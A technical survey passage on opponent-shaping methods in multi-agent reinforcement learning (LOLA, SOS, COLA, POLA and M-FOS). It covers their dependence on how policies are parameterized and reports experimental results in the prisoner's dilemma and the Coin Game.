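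In the 2018 Coin Game, opponent modelling lowered the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour from about 80% to about 60%. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the inferred parameters, which adds variance and bias to the gradients. They also note that an agent cannot recover its opponent's exact weights, since the opponent could, for example, permute the weights in its fully connected layers.

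However, permuting the weights would not by itself change the forecast. A permutation matrix $P$ satisfies $PP^{\top}=I$, so $M_2$ stays the same and the gradient step has the same effect on behaviour. Rescaling the weights does change the forecast. In a layer of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 leaves the policy unchanged but alters $M_2$, much as the weights (4, 0.25) did above. The Coin Game experiment does not separate this problem from ordinary fitting error.

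A later test on the iterated prisoner's dilemma does. Zhao and colleagues gave the LOLA agents ordinary tabular policies and changed only how they modelled their opponents. The models learned from unlimited data, which is equivalent to learning directly from the policy, so they had no sampling error. The transformed model used a matrix of the same kind as before, but now the parameter for mutual defection affected the other four states. At $f=1.33$ the agents learned these average policies:

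| Opponent model | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Transformed tabular | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A poor choice of parameters for the opponent model can therefore prevent cooperation even if the model predicts the opponent's current play perfectly. This may be because the transformation distorts the forecast of how the opponent will learn. If the opponent's gradient points equally towards defection in every state, the transformed model predicts that the opponent will cooperate more after mutual defection, which weakens the reason to reward it only when it cooperates.

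Modelling the opponent with a network did no harm, although using networks for both agents' own policies led to frequent defection at the same factor. Zhao and colleagues believe that the opponent's predicted step is less sensitive to the parameters because it usually points towards defection in every state. The LOLA agent has to learn different responses in different states, and its update depends on second derivatives. So with networks, most of the damage may come from $M_1$, which changes the agent's path but not its stationary points. The opponent's matrix can move those points, but this may be a smaller problem in practice.

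### Should the forecast depend on the opponent's parameters?

LOLA's dependence on parameterization can reasonably be defended, because a real opponent learns by changing its own parameters, and two opponents that play identically today may play differently after one step. If $\theta^2=3\phi^2$, an opponent that takes ordinary gradient steps on $\phi^2$ moves nine times as far in $\theta^2$ as one that stores $\theta^2$ directly, and a shaping agent that ignored this would predict the wrong step.

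*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) generalizes this view. The opponent has an internal state and a rule for updating it, and the shaping term is the derivative of the shaper's return through that rule. LOLA is the case where the state is the opponent's parameters and the rule is a gradient step. On this account, opponents with different update rules should receive different shaping terms.

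The objection is strongest when the shaping agent knows exactly how its opponent learns. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, for example, assumes access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients. The objection does not hold for an agent that has to infer its opponent's policy from moves, because the weights it fits have no particular connection to the ones the opponent is updating.

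Even with the opponent's true weights, LOLA's look-ahead step is often a poor forecast of the opponent's update. LOLA assumes a look-ahead rate, which Willi and colleagues note may differ from the opponent's real learning rate. Zhao and colleagues tuned this rate to get more cooperation. When two LOLA agents meet, neither takes the naive step that the other predicts, so *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes LOLA as differentiating through an "imagined" naive update.

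The optimizer can add another mismatch. In their experiments with sampled games, Zhao and colleagues followed LOLA-DiCE in simulating the opponent with plain gradient steps but updating the actual policies with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient according to its recent size. The real opponent's step then differs from the one $M_2$ describes.

LOLA's timing is also wrong. It computes the opponent's step as if the opponent could respond to agent 1's new parameters, but Letcher and colleagues point out that the opponent cannot see them until the next step. The shaping term therefore describes an influence on later learning, so an exact forecast of the current step is of limited use.

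In the one-number game, an accurate one-step forecast leads to a poor long-run choice. Whatever its scale, the opponent eventually matches agent 1, so agent 1's long-run return is $\theta^1-\tfrac12(\theta^1)^2$, which is highest at $\theta^1=1$. LOLA instead settles at 0.1 against one opponent and 0.9 against the other. The scale determines how quickly the opponent follows, but an agent that looks only one step ahead treats a slow follower as if it would barely follow.

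The objection concerns only $M_2$. Forecasting the opponent accurately does not justify making agent 1's own update depend on how agent 1 parameterizes its policy, and the network experiments suggest that this dependence may matter more than the dependence on $M_2$.

### SOS and COLA

Two earlier corrections to LOLA do not make it invariant, so agents with equal policies can still receive updates that make their policies different. Zhao and colleagues state this for both corrections, and the one-number game shows how each fails.

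The first is SOS, or Stable Opponent Shaping, the rule with which Letcher and colleagues scale down LOLA's shaping term. It multiplies the term by a weight between 0 and 1. Let $\xi_0$ be the update without the shaping term and $s$ the shaping term, each covering both agents' parameters. If the two conflict, so that $\langle s,\xi_0\rangle$ is negative, the first part of the criterion sets the weight to

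$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{-a\,\lVert\xi_0\rVert^2}{\langle s,\xi_0\rangle}\right\},$$

where $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1. A second part reduces the weight when the ordinary gradients are small. Lengths and inner products depend on the units of the parameters, so the weight does too. In the one-number game, let $\theta^1=\theta^2=0.5$, $a=0.5$ and both rates be 0.1, and suppose the gradients are too large for the second part to apply. The weight is then 1 if $\theta^2=\phi^2$ and about 0.30 if $\theta^2=3\phi^2$.

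SOS removes part of the problem. With a small enough look-ahead rate, its agents can stop only at points where naive learners would also stop, and a linear change of parameters does not move those points. Agent 1 therefore settles at 0 under either scale. Its return there is also 0, so in this game SOS removes the dependence on scale by giving up the gain from shaping.

In COLA, the method of Willi and colleagues, the two agents' updates $f_1$ and $f_2$ predict each other correctly if they satisfy

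$$f_1=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2),\qquad f_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2).$$

Both equations contain ordinary gradients with respect to the parameters. In the one-number game they have a single linear solution, under which agent 1 settles at $\eta(1-\eta)k^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, this is 0.09 when $\theta^2=\phi^2$ and 0.81 when $\theta^2=3\phi^2$. The agents predict each other perfectly in both cases, so mutual consistency does not make the result independent of the parameterization.

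The parameters also affect how well COLA's networks learn these updates. Willi and colleagues train the networks on randomly sampled policies. In games where actions are probabilities, they draw the log-odds uniformly between −7 and 7. About 69% of the sampled probabilities are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% if the probabilities themselves were drawn uniformly. The networks are therefore trained on relatively few of the near-random policies that agents usually start with.

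### Natural gradients as a partial remedy

The natural gradient corrects for the scale of the parameters by measuring how much each one changes the policy. It replaces the ordinary gradient $\nabla V$ with $F^{-1}\nabla V$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the score function with itself.

Under the change of parameters $\theta=Q\phi$, the score picks up a factor of $Q^{\top}$, so the Fisher matrix for $\phi$ is $Q^{\top}FQ$. The natural step in $\phi$, translated back into $\theta$, is

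$$\delta\,Q\,(Q^{\top}FQ)^{-1}Q^{\top}\nabla_\theta V=\delta\,F^{-1}\nabla_\theta V ,$$

and $Q$ has cancelled. For a single probability $p$, the Fisher information is $1/(p(1-p))$ if the agent stores $p$ and $p(1-p)$ if it stores the log-odds. In the earlier one-round game, two agents that cooperated with probability 0.9 moved to 0.8 and 0.899 after an ordinary step of size 0.1. With natural gradients both move to 0.891.

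A LOLA agent would need to make this replacement both in its own step and in the opponent's look-ahead step. Correcting only its own step would remove $M_1$ but leave $M_2$ in the shaping term. With both corrections, the threshold for rewarding cooperation in the two-round game is 0.5 at $q=0.5$, whether the opponent stores the probability or its log-odds.

The remedy is partial because the cancellation is exact only for linear changes of parameters or infinitely small steps. If the step size in the one-round game is 5 instead of 0.1, the agent that stores the probability moves it from 0.9 to 0.45, while the agent that stores the log-odds moves to a probability of 0.06. Large steps matter because LOLA defects when the look-ahead rate is too low, and tabular LOLA relied on a large learning rate to find tit-for-tat at every factor.

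Networks add practical difficulties. A network with 10,000 weights has a Fisher matrix with 100 million entries. The matrix is not invertible if different weights can produce the same policy. Programmers usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible, but this brings back some dependence on the parameters. The Fisher matrix also averages over the states the agents visit, and in a repeated game agent 1's policy affects those states. Differentiating through the opponent's natural step therefore also requires differentiating through the opponent's Fisher matrix.

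*Symmetric (optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient For Multi-agent Learning With Parameter Convergence* (Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2022) shows that policy parameters may fail to converge when several agents use the standard natural policy gradient. This can happen even with regularized costs, where earlier work had proved strong convergence guarantees for the policies.

Zhao and colleagues' method, proximal LOLA, includes a penalty in the objective for changing the agent's policy. A natural gradient step approximates the best change under such a penalty, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. Zhao and colleagues did not test a natural-gradient version of LOLA.

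## 2022: proximal LOLA, an update defined on policies

A natural gradient step corrects for the parameterization only if the step is small. Proximal LOLA (POLA), introduced by Zhao and colleagues, removes this condition by restating LOLA's optimization problem entirely in terms of policies, so the exact update does not depend on how an agent parameterizes them. In most games that update is too hard to compute, and the algorithms that approximate it reintroduce some dependence on the parameterization.

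### The proximal operator

A proximal update weighs the improvement at a new point against the distance to it. For a loss $f$ and a current point $v$, the proximal operator is

$$\mathrm{prox}_{\lambda f}(v)=\arg\min_x\Big(f(x)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert x-v\rVert^2\Big),$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes movement cheaper. Replacing $f$ with its tangent at $v$ turns this into an ordinary gradient step. The quantity to minimize becomes $f(v)+\nabla f(v)^{\top}(x-v)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert x-v\rVert^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

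$$\nabla f(v)+\frac{x-v}{\lambda}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=v-\lambda\nabla f(v).$$

The two updates differ when steps are long. With $f(x)=x^2/2$, $v=1$ and $\lambda=3$, gradient steps go to −2, then to 4, and keep growing in magnitude. The proximal update goes to 0.25 and continues towards the minimum at zero.

A gradient step implicitly penalizes the squared distance between the old and new parameter vectors. LOLA depends on the parameterization because this distance need not match the difference between the old and new policies.

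### Ideal POLA

POLA penalizes the distance between policies instead. Let $L^i=-V^i$ be agent $i$'s loss, and let $D(\pi\|\rho)$ be a divergence, a measure of how far policy $\rho$ is from policy $\pi$ that is zero when they are equal. If agent 1 were to adopt a candidate policy $\pi$, the opponent's predicted response would be

$$\hat\pi^2(\pi)=\arg\min_{\rho}\Big(L^2(\pi,\rho)+\beta_{\text{in}}\,D(\pi^2\|\rho)\Big).$$

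Agent 1 then chooses the candidate that does best once the opponent has responded:

$$\pi^1_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{\pi}\Big(L^1\big(\pi,\hat\pi^2(\pi)\big)+\beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi^1\|\pi)\Big).$$

The inner penalty $\beta_{\text{in}}$ limits how far the opponent moves, and the outer penalty $\beta_{\text{out}}$ limits how far agent 1 moves. Zhao and colleagues call this update ideal POLA.

Replacing both divergences with squared distances between parameters, and both objectives with their linear approximations, turns this update into LOLA, because each minimization becomes a gradient step. The inner one becomes the naive look-ahead step, and the outer one becomes a gradient step on agent 1's return after the look-ahead. This is the direct version of LOLA, which Zhao and colleagues use throughout because they found it more consistent than the Taylor version.

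### Why equal policies receive equal updates

An update is invariant to parameterization if agents that start with equal policies also end with equal policies, even if their parameters differ before and after the update. To see that ideal POLA has this property, suppose two programs store the same pair of starting policies in different parameters.

1. Take any candidate policy for agent 1. The opponent's loss depends only on how the two agents play, and the penalty depends only on the opponent's old and new policies. Both programs therefore give every possible response the same score. If one response has the lowest score, both programs predict it.
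2. Since the predicted responses agree, both programs also give every candidate for agent 1 the same score. If one candidate has the lowest score, both programs choose it.

Zhao and colleagues' proof assumes that only one parameter vector attains the minimum in each step. This is false for any network whose weights can change without changing the policy. The proof still holds under the weaker assumption that all the minimizing vectors give the same policy.

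Ties between different policies are an exception. Suppose an agent's policy is a number $x$ between −1 and 1, its loss is $-x^2$, it starts at zero, and its penalty is $\beta x^2/2$. If $\beta$ is below 2, the policies 1 and −1 are equally good, so the algorithm determines which one is chosen, and the result may depend on the parameters. If $\beta$ is above 2, zero is the only minimum. Local minima cause the same difficulty in practice, since a gradient method can stop at different ones under different parameterizations.

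Both programs must also be able to represent the same policies, because a network too small to represent tit-for-tat cannot learn it under any update rule.

### What invariance leaves open

Invariance does not determine which divergence to use. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent scores 1 point less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does. The table shows the updated cooperation probability for an agent that starts at 0.9, with a penalty strength of 0.2. The first two rows use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for cooperation probabilities $p$ and $p'$ is $p\ln\frac{p}{p'}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p'}$.

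| Penalty on moving from the old policy to the new one | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old policy first | 0.18 |
| KL divergence, new policy first | 0.06 |
| Half the squared difference in probability | 0 |

Each result is the same whether the agent stores the probability or its log-odds, but a natural gradient step of the corresponding size, 5, gave 0.45 or 0.06, depending on which one the agent stored. Zhao and colleagues use the first penalty in the table, though *LOQA* describes POLA's penalty as a squared distance.

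An experimenter must also choose how to average the divergence over states. An even average gives each of the five states in the one-step game a weight of 1/5. Weighting by visits gives a state that occurs in 1% of rounds a weight of 1/100, so the penalty for changing the policy there is 20 times smaller, although sampled play also contains less information about what to do in that state.

The inner penalty matters even more because it determines how strongly the agent shapes its opponent. In the earlier one-number game, agent 1 wants $\theta^1$ near zero and $\theta^2$ large, while agent 2 wants to match agent 1. Treat the numbers themselves as the policies and half their squared difference as the divergence. Raising $\theta^1$ by 1 then raises the predicted response by $1/(1+\beta_{\text{in}})$, and agent 1 settles at

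$$\theta^1=\frac{1}{1+\beta_{\text{in}}},$$

whatever units either agent uses for its parameters. This is 0.1 if $\beta_{\text{in}}=9$ and 0.9 if $\beta_{\text{in}}=1/9$. LOLA reached the same two values when the opponent's units changed. POLA thus replaces an accidental influence on the outcome with a setting that the experimenter controls. The outer penalty affects only how fast agent 1 gets there.

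The two-round prisoner's dilemma also still has a threshold. If the opponent cooperates half the time, an agent that uses the KL penalty and doesn't yet reciprocate starts to reward cooperation only if $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is below about 2.2.

Invariance does not fix LOLA's failure on the tandem, where riders who shape each other push too hard. With half the squared difference as the divergence and $\beta_{\text{in}}=10$, ideal POLA settles at a combined force of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for direct LOLA at the corresponding rate of 0.1. Each POLA rider receives about −0.30, while naive learners receive 0. Two POLA agents also mispredict each other, because each expects a naive response from an opponent that is itself shaping.

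### Outer POLA

The first practical algorithm, outer POLA, is for games with an exact formula for the return. It keeps the outer problem but replaces the inner one with an ordinary gradient step:

1. Set the candidate parameters equal to agent 1's current ones.
2. Compute the gradient step that the opponent would take from its current parameters if agent 1 played the candidate policy.
3. Take a gradient step on the candidate to reduce agent 1's loss after the opponent's step plus the penalty, which is a KL divergence averaged evenly over states. Differentiate through the opponent's step.
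4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidate stops changing, then adopt it.

The first pass is a LOLA step because the penalty has zero gradient at the current policy, so it has no effect until the candidate policy has moved.

If the loop converges to a unique minimum, agent 1's parameters no longer affect the result. The opponent's parameters still do, because step 2 is a gradient step in those parameters. In the one-number game, outer POLA settles at 0.1 when the opponent stores $\theta^2$ directly and at 0.9 when it stores $\theta^2/3$, the same values as LOLA. In the previous section's notation, outer POLA removes $M_1$ but leaves $M_2$.

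Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found it far less sensitive than LOLA in practice. When they applied one update to two networks with the same policy but different weights, the resulting policies were much more similar under outer POLA. They then ran it on the one-step-memory game with the same three kinds of policy on which they had tested LOLA. These are outer POLA's average probabilities of cooperating over 20 runs:

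| Factor $f$ | Policy | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Tabular | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 1.1 | Network | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 1.1 | Transformed | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1.33 | Tabular | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 1.33 | Network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 1.33 | Transformed | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
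| 1.6 | Tabular | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1.6 | Network | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 1.6 | Transformed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

At $f=1.33$, the standard prisoner's dilemma, networks trained with outer POLA cooperated after mutual cooperation with an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.41 for LOLA. With the transformed policies, outer POLA learned to reciprocate at every factor except the lowest, while LOLA never found tit-for-tat. Outer POLA doesn't correct for the opponent's parameterization, so these results support the earlier suggestion that most of LOLA's trouble with networks comes from the agent's own parameters.

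The rows for a given factor still differ. At a factor of 1.33, the probability of cooperating with a partner that has just defected is 0.08 for tables and 0.45 for networks.

Such forgiveness can give a partner reason to defect, and the tit-for-tat criterion allows any probability below 0.65 at every factor. At $f=1.1$, each player gets 0.10 per round from mutual cooperation. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating would get about 0.17 against either the tabular or the network average, but only 0.05 against true tit-for-tat, which tabular LOLA learned at this factor. Individual runs may differ from the averages, but the criterion evidently admits policies that reward defection. At $f=1.33$, cooperating is still the better reply to the network average.

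### Solving the inner problem too

When Zhao and colleagues ran their test of opponent models with POLA, they used another approximation. The simulated opponent took 100 to 200 gradient steps on its penalized objective, and agent 1 then took a single step. At $f=1.33$ the agents, whose own policies were again tabular, learned these average policies:

| Opponent model | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
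|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Transformed tabular | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

With the transformed model, LOLA cooperated after mutual cooperation with a probability of only 0.23. The researchers attribute the small differences that remain under POLA to the number of inner steps, which they consider fairly small for full invariance.

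The one-number game shows why so many steps can be necessary. Suppose the simulated opponent takes gradient steps of size 0.05 on its penalized objective, with $\beta_{\text{in}}=1$. With the exact solution, agent 1 would settle at 0.5.

| Inner steps | Agent 1 settles at, if the opponent stores $\theta^2$ | if the opponent stores $\theta^2/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
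| 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty has no effect on the first step, so taking one step gives the same result as LOLA. After two steps, the penalty has acted only once, and the result still depends heavily on the opponent's units. The two columns agree only after many steps.

### POLA-DiCE

When there is no formula for the return, POLA-DiCE estimates it from simulated games. Each update of agent 1 works as follows:

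1. Set the candidate for agent 1 equal to its current parameters.
2. Reset the simulated opponent to the opponent's current parameters.
3. Play a batch of games, then take a gradient step on the simulated opponent's estimated loss plus its penalty. Do this $K$ times, keeping the record of operations.
4. Play another batch and take a gradient step on the candidate's estimated loss plus its penalty, differentiating through all $K$ steps of the opponent.
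5. Return to step 2 until the candidate has taken $M$ steps, then adopt it.

The penalties are KL divergences averaged over the states visited in the current batch. Zhao and colleagues get the derivatives from Loaded DiCE with every pair of moves at full weight. They set the generalized advantage estimation parameter, called $\tau$ earlier, to 1. The estimate still uses the value function outside the baseline, because it adds the predicted value of the last state to the end of each 50-round game. At a discount factor of 0.96, an error in that prediction changes the estimated return from the start of the game by about 13% of the error's size.

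With $M=1$ and no penalties, POLA-DiCE is LOLA-DiCE. The experiments used $M=200$ outer steps but only two inner steps, or four in one case. POLA-DiCE therefore approximates ideal POLA much more closely for agent 1 than for the opponent, because with two inner steps the opponent's penalty affects only the second.

Each POLA update uses $M(K+1)$ batches of games. With $M = 200$ outer steps, $K = 2$ inner steps and 2,000 games per batch, that is 600 batches, or 1.2 million games. A LOLA-DiCE update with one inner step uses 4,000 games. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare the methods by outer steps, counting one POLA update as 200 LOLA-DiCE updates. With this comparison, POLA needs only 1.5 times as many games. The agents play in a simulator that is assumed to reproduce the game's rules perfectly.

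Memory limits the number of inner steps because the program has to store the operations of every step until it has differentiated the outer loss. More steps therefore mean smaller batches and noisier derivatives, so adding steps to reduce the dependence on parameters can increase the estimation error.

### Reusing the same games

Each inner step needs a new batch because the simulated opponent's policy has changed. A variant in the appendix uses only one batch for the whole inner loop. It is based on PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates a policy several times using the same games. PPO weights each recorded action by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was played. The variant puts these ratios into the DiCE operator in place of the log-probabilities.

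With two inner steps, this reduces the number of batches per outer step from three to two. Reusing games across the 200 outer steps would save far more batches, but when Zhao and colleagues tried that, agents learned reciprocity much less consistently. They note that such reuse can work only if the higher-order derivatives from the first batch remain accurate as the policy changes.

The form of the operator suggests why they might not. In the mixed derivative, the term for a pair of moves contains only the ratios for those two moves, even though the moves between them also affected how likely the game was to reach the later one. If 20 moves in between have each become 5% more likely, the term should count about 2.7 times as much as it does. PPO makes a similar omission in first derivatives, but the omission can hurt a shaping agent more, because reciprocity depends on pairs of moves from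 different rounds. Playing a new batch every few outer steps might work as a compromise, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.

### The prisoner's dilemma with full history

In the next experiment, agents could remember the whole game instead of only the last round. Their policies were recurrent networks with 64 hidden units, the factor was 1.33, and the results are averages over ten random seeds. These are the main settings, together with those for the Coin Game:

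| | Full history | Coin Game | Coin Game, opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner steps, $K$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Outer steps, $M$ | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Inner penalty, $\beta_{\text{in}}$ | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Outer penalty, $\beta_{\text{out}}$ | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Inner learning rate | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Simulated games per update | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 2 million |

POLA-DiCE agents almost always cooperated with each other and came close to the highest possible joint return. LOLA-DiCE agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned constant defection, so their average return was low. Zhao and colleagues tried eight inner learning rates for LOLA, as well as two inner steps, but none of these changes made it more consistent.

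"Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests the trained agents against a program that always defects, to rule out unconditional cooperation. Against this program, an unconditional cooperator would score about -1/3 per round, and the best possible score is zero. POLA agents defected with high probability and scored close to zero.

The agents behaved similarly when they had to model their opponents from observed actions, without access to the opponents' parameters. However, they had plenty of data, since each agent fitted its model to 200 batches of 2,000 games, or 20 million rounds, between updates. The model had the same architecture as the agent's own network, and the agents still used the opponent's rewards to learn the opponent's value function.

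### The Coin Game and the conflict with the 2018 result

POLA-DiCE agents also learned to cooperate in the 3×3 Coin Game. Their average score was close to the maximum of 1/3 of a point per step, and they collected a larger share of coins in their own colour than LOLA-DiCE agents did. Against a program that takes the shortest path to every coin, they defected and scored close to zero, the best possible result. They cooperated slightly less with opponent modelling, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to noise in the models. They also found that using more than four inner steps did not help, and suspect that the smaller batches were the reason.

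LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to defect all the time, and their later training was very unstable. This seems to contradict Foerster and colleagues, whose LOLA agents collected about 80% of their coins in their own colour. Zhao and colleagues advise against a direct comparison because they changed several things:

- They fixed bugs in the game, including the one that affected ties. When both players reach a coin together, both now collect it.
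- They used LOLA-DiCE instead of the original estimator.
- Their games were shorter, to save time and memory.
- Their networks were larger and of a different recurrent type, which may be harder to train.

Short games alone are an unlikely explanation, because Stastny and colleagues obtained cooperation from LOLA in 40-step games, and Zhao and colleagues' games lasted 50 steps. However, Stastny and colleagues used different code and a different discount factor, so their result does not show whether LOLA would cooperate in the corrected game. Zhao and colleagues did not run the original estimator in that game, which would help to separate the causes. Their experiment is good evidence that POLA-DiCE does better than LOLA-DiCE under the same conditions, but it does not establish that the bug caused the cooperation reported in 2018.

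### Invariance or more outer steps?

Besides its penalty, POLA differs from LOLA in how many steps an agent takes against a fixed opponent. A LOLA agent takes one step before facing an updated opponent, while a POLA agent can take 200. The POLA agent may learn to reciprocate simply because it has longer to work out a response. Using a new batch for each step also averages out some of the noise in the second derivatives.

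In the sampled experiments, most of the improvement seems to come from the outer loop. LOLA-DiCE did no better with two inner steps than with one, and the inner penalty affects only the second of POLA-DiCE's two inner steps. The largest remaining difference is POLA-DiCE's 200 outer steps and their penalty. Zhao and colleagues also report that adding outer steps helped more than adding inner steps.

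It is still unclear whether the outer penalty matters or only the number of steps. In the full-history game, outer penalties of 30, 100 and 200 gave similar results. Cooperation may be robust to the size of the update, or 200 steps may have been too few for the penalty to have much effect. In the latter case, the outer loop would be far from the invariant solution.

The experiment on opponent models provides the clearest evidence for invariance. Agent 1 took only one outer step, so repeated outer steps cannot explain why POLA succeeded with the transformed model when LOLA failed. The simulated opponent took 100 to 200 steps instead of one, which may have changed how far it moved as well as how much its parameters mattered. But POLA's average policies were nearly the same for all three models, as one would expect from an approximately invariant update.

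No experiment in the paper distinguishes between the two explanations for the agent's own policy. A suitable control would take the same number of outer steps but penalize the squared distance between weights. If this also produced tit-for-tat in networks, the extra steps would explain most of the result. Failure even with a well-chosen penalty strength would support the invariance explanation.

### POLA in later work

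Other researchers have reproduced parts of these results. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the released code for outer POLA to within $10^{-9}$ with their own implementation and reproduced the published comparison across policy types. *LOQA* reports that in the 3×3 Coin Game, ten trained POLA agents lost only 0.03 points per step to a constant defector.

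*LOQA* tested three POLA runs at each grid size against a threshold that required both cooperation between learners and resistance to an agent that always defects. No run met the threshold on any grid larger than 3×3. The runs used the settings from POLA's code repository at every size, so better tuning might have helped.

A constant defector is also an easy opponent to resist. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) used a tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move, to approximate the best response to trained POLA agents in the Coin Game. The search earned more than it would have by cooperating fully, so the POLA agents were exploitable. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this to POLA's small number of look-ahead steps. Their own method trains against an approximate best response, which amounts to solving POLA's inner problem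 with no penalty. Similarly, the forgiving policies in the one-step game hold up against constant defection but lose to alternation.

POLA also did worse in a tournament of learning algorithms than its earlier results suggested. Lee and colleagues entered a tabular version with opponent modelling, based on outer POLA, in an iterated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points per round. Each pair of learners played 50 matches of 20 rounds. POLA averaged 1.79 points per round against the other entrants and finished fifth of nine, while LOLA with opponent modelling averaged 1.96 and came second. When each entrant played a copy of itself, with scores rescaled so that the worst entrant got 0 and the best got 1, POLA scored 0.06 and LOLA 0.43. Against a naive learner, POLA averaged 3.75 points and the learner 1.26, so POLA exploited the learner instead of getting it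 to cooperate.

Invariance was unlikely to help much under these conditions. The policies were tabular, and LOLA had already found tit-for-tat with tabular policies in every run of the 2022 experiments. The scores also cover the whole learning period, which was only 50 updates, each based on 20 rounds of observations. They are still a reason not to treat POLA as better than LOLA in every setting, since an update that doesn't depend on how the policy is parameterized can still perform poorly with little time or data.

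## 2022 to 2026: first-order alternatives and the continued use of DiCE

POLA made the shaping update less sensitive to how an agent parameterizes its policy, but it still needs second derivatives and hundreds of batches of simulated games per update. From 2022 on, several methods shape an opponent with first derivatives alone. In M-FOS and COALA-PG, the shaping agent observes the results of the opponent's actual learning. LOQA and Advantage Alignment instead assume the opponent prefers actions from which it expects high returns.

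### M-FOS: learning from the opponent's real updates

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a complete policy. Their method, M-FOS, works as follows in the iterated prisoner's dilemma:

1. Give both agents random policies.
2. Feed both agents' parameters to a neural network, the meta-policy, which chooses agent 1's next policy. Meanwhile the opponent updates its own policy by its usual learning rule.
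3. Compute agent 1's return when the two new policies play each other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times, then adjust the meta-policy to raise the total return.

M-FOS treats the opponent's learning rule as part of the environment. The score-function estimator never differentiates the environment, so M-FOS needs no model of how the opponent learns. It also accounts for a hundred updates, compared with one for LOLA.

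M-FOS estimates the gradient of this total return with respect to the meta-policy's parameters. The estimator credits each chosen policy with the returns of all later games, so the noise grows with the number of opponent updates. In the matrix games, the returns are exact, so the noise comes only from the random starting policies and the meta-policy's random choices. Lu and colleagues used 4,096 sequences of a hundred games per update. They also trained meta-policies with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks instead of estimating a gradient.

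They report the better of the two results for each opponent, but the appendix gives both. Each cell below shows the return per round in the prisoner's dilemma, first for the agent named on the left and then for its opponent. LOLA and the naive learner used exact derivatives. Each experiment had ten runs.

| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.09, −1.09 |
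| M-FOS trained with PPO | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.03, −1.02 |
| M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm | −0.75, −1.69 | −0.73, −2.09 |

Lu and colleagues describe M-FOS as the first learning algorithm to exploit LOLA, but only the version trained with a genetic algorithm did so. The version trained with PPO and LOLA cooperated almost perfectly. The game and the objective were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the optimizer.

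The PPO version did much better than LOLA against the naive learner, by exploiting the learner. It played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between defection and a policy that drew the learner back to cooperation. The learner's gradient steps were too slow to keep up with these changes, so it earned less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

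Two M-FOS agents that train each other are ordinary independent learners in the larger game, so they can fail in the same way as naive learners. Lu and colleagues therefore began training against naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. With this schedule, pairs of M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 per round and mostly learned tit-for-tat. Their cooperation may therefore depend on the schedule as well as the method.

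M-FOS responds to the opponent's parameterization through the opponent's actual learning. Two opponents that play alike but store their policies differently learn differently, and the meta-policy can learn this from experience. In the matrix games, it also takes the opponents' parameters as input, which is practical for five numbers but not for a large network. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the alternative of giving the meta-policy records of past games.

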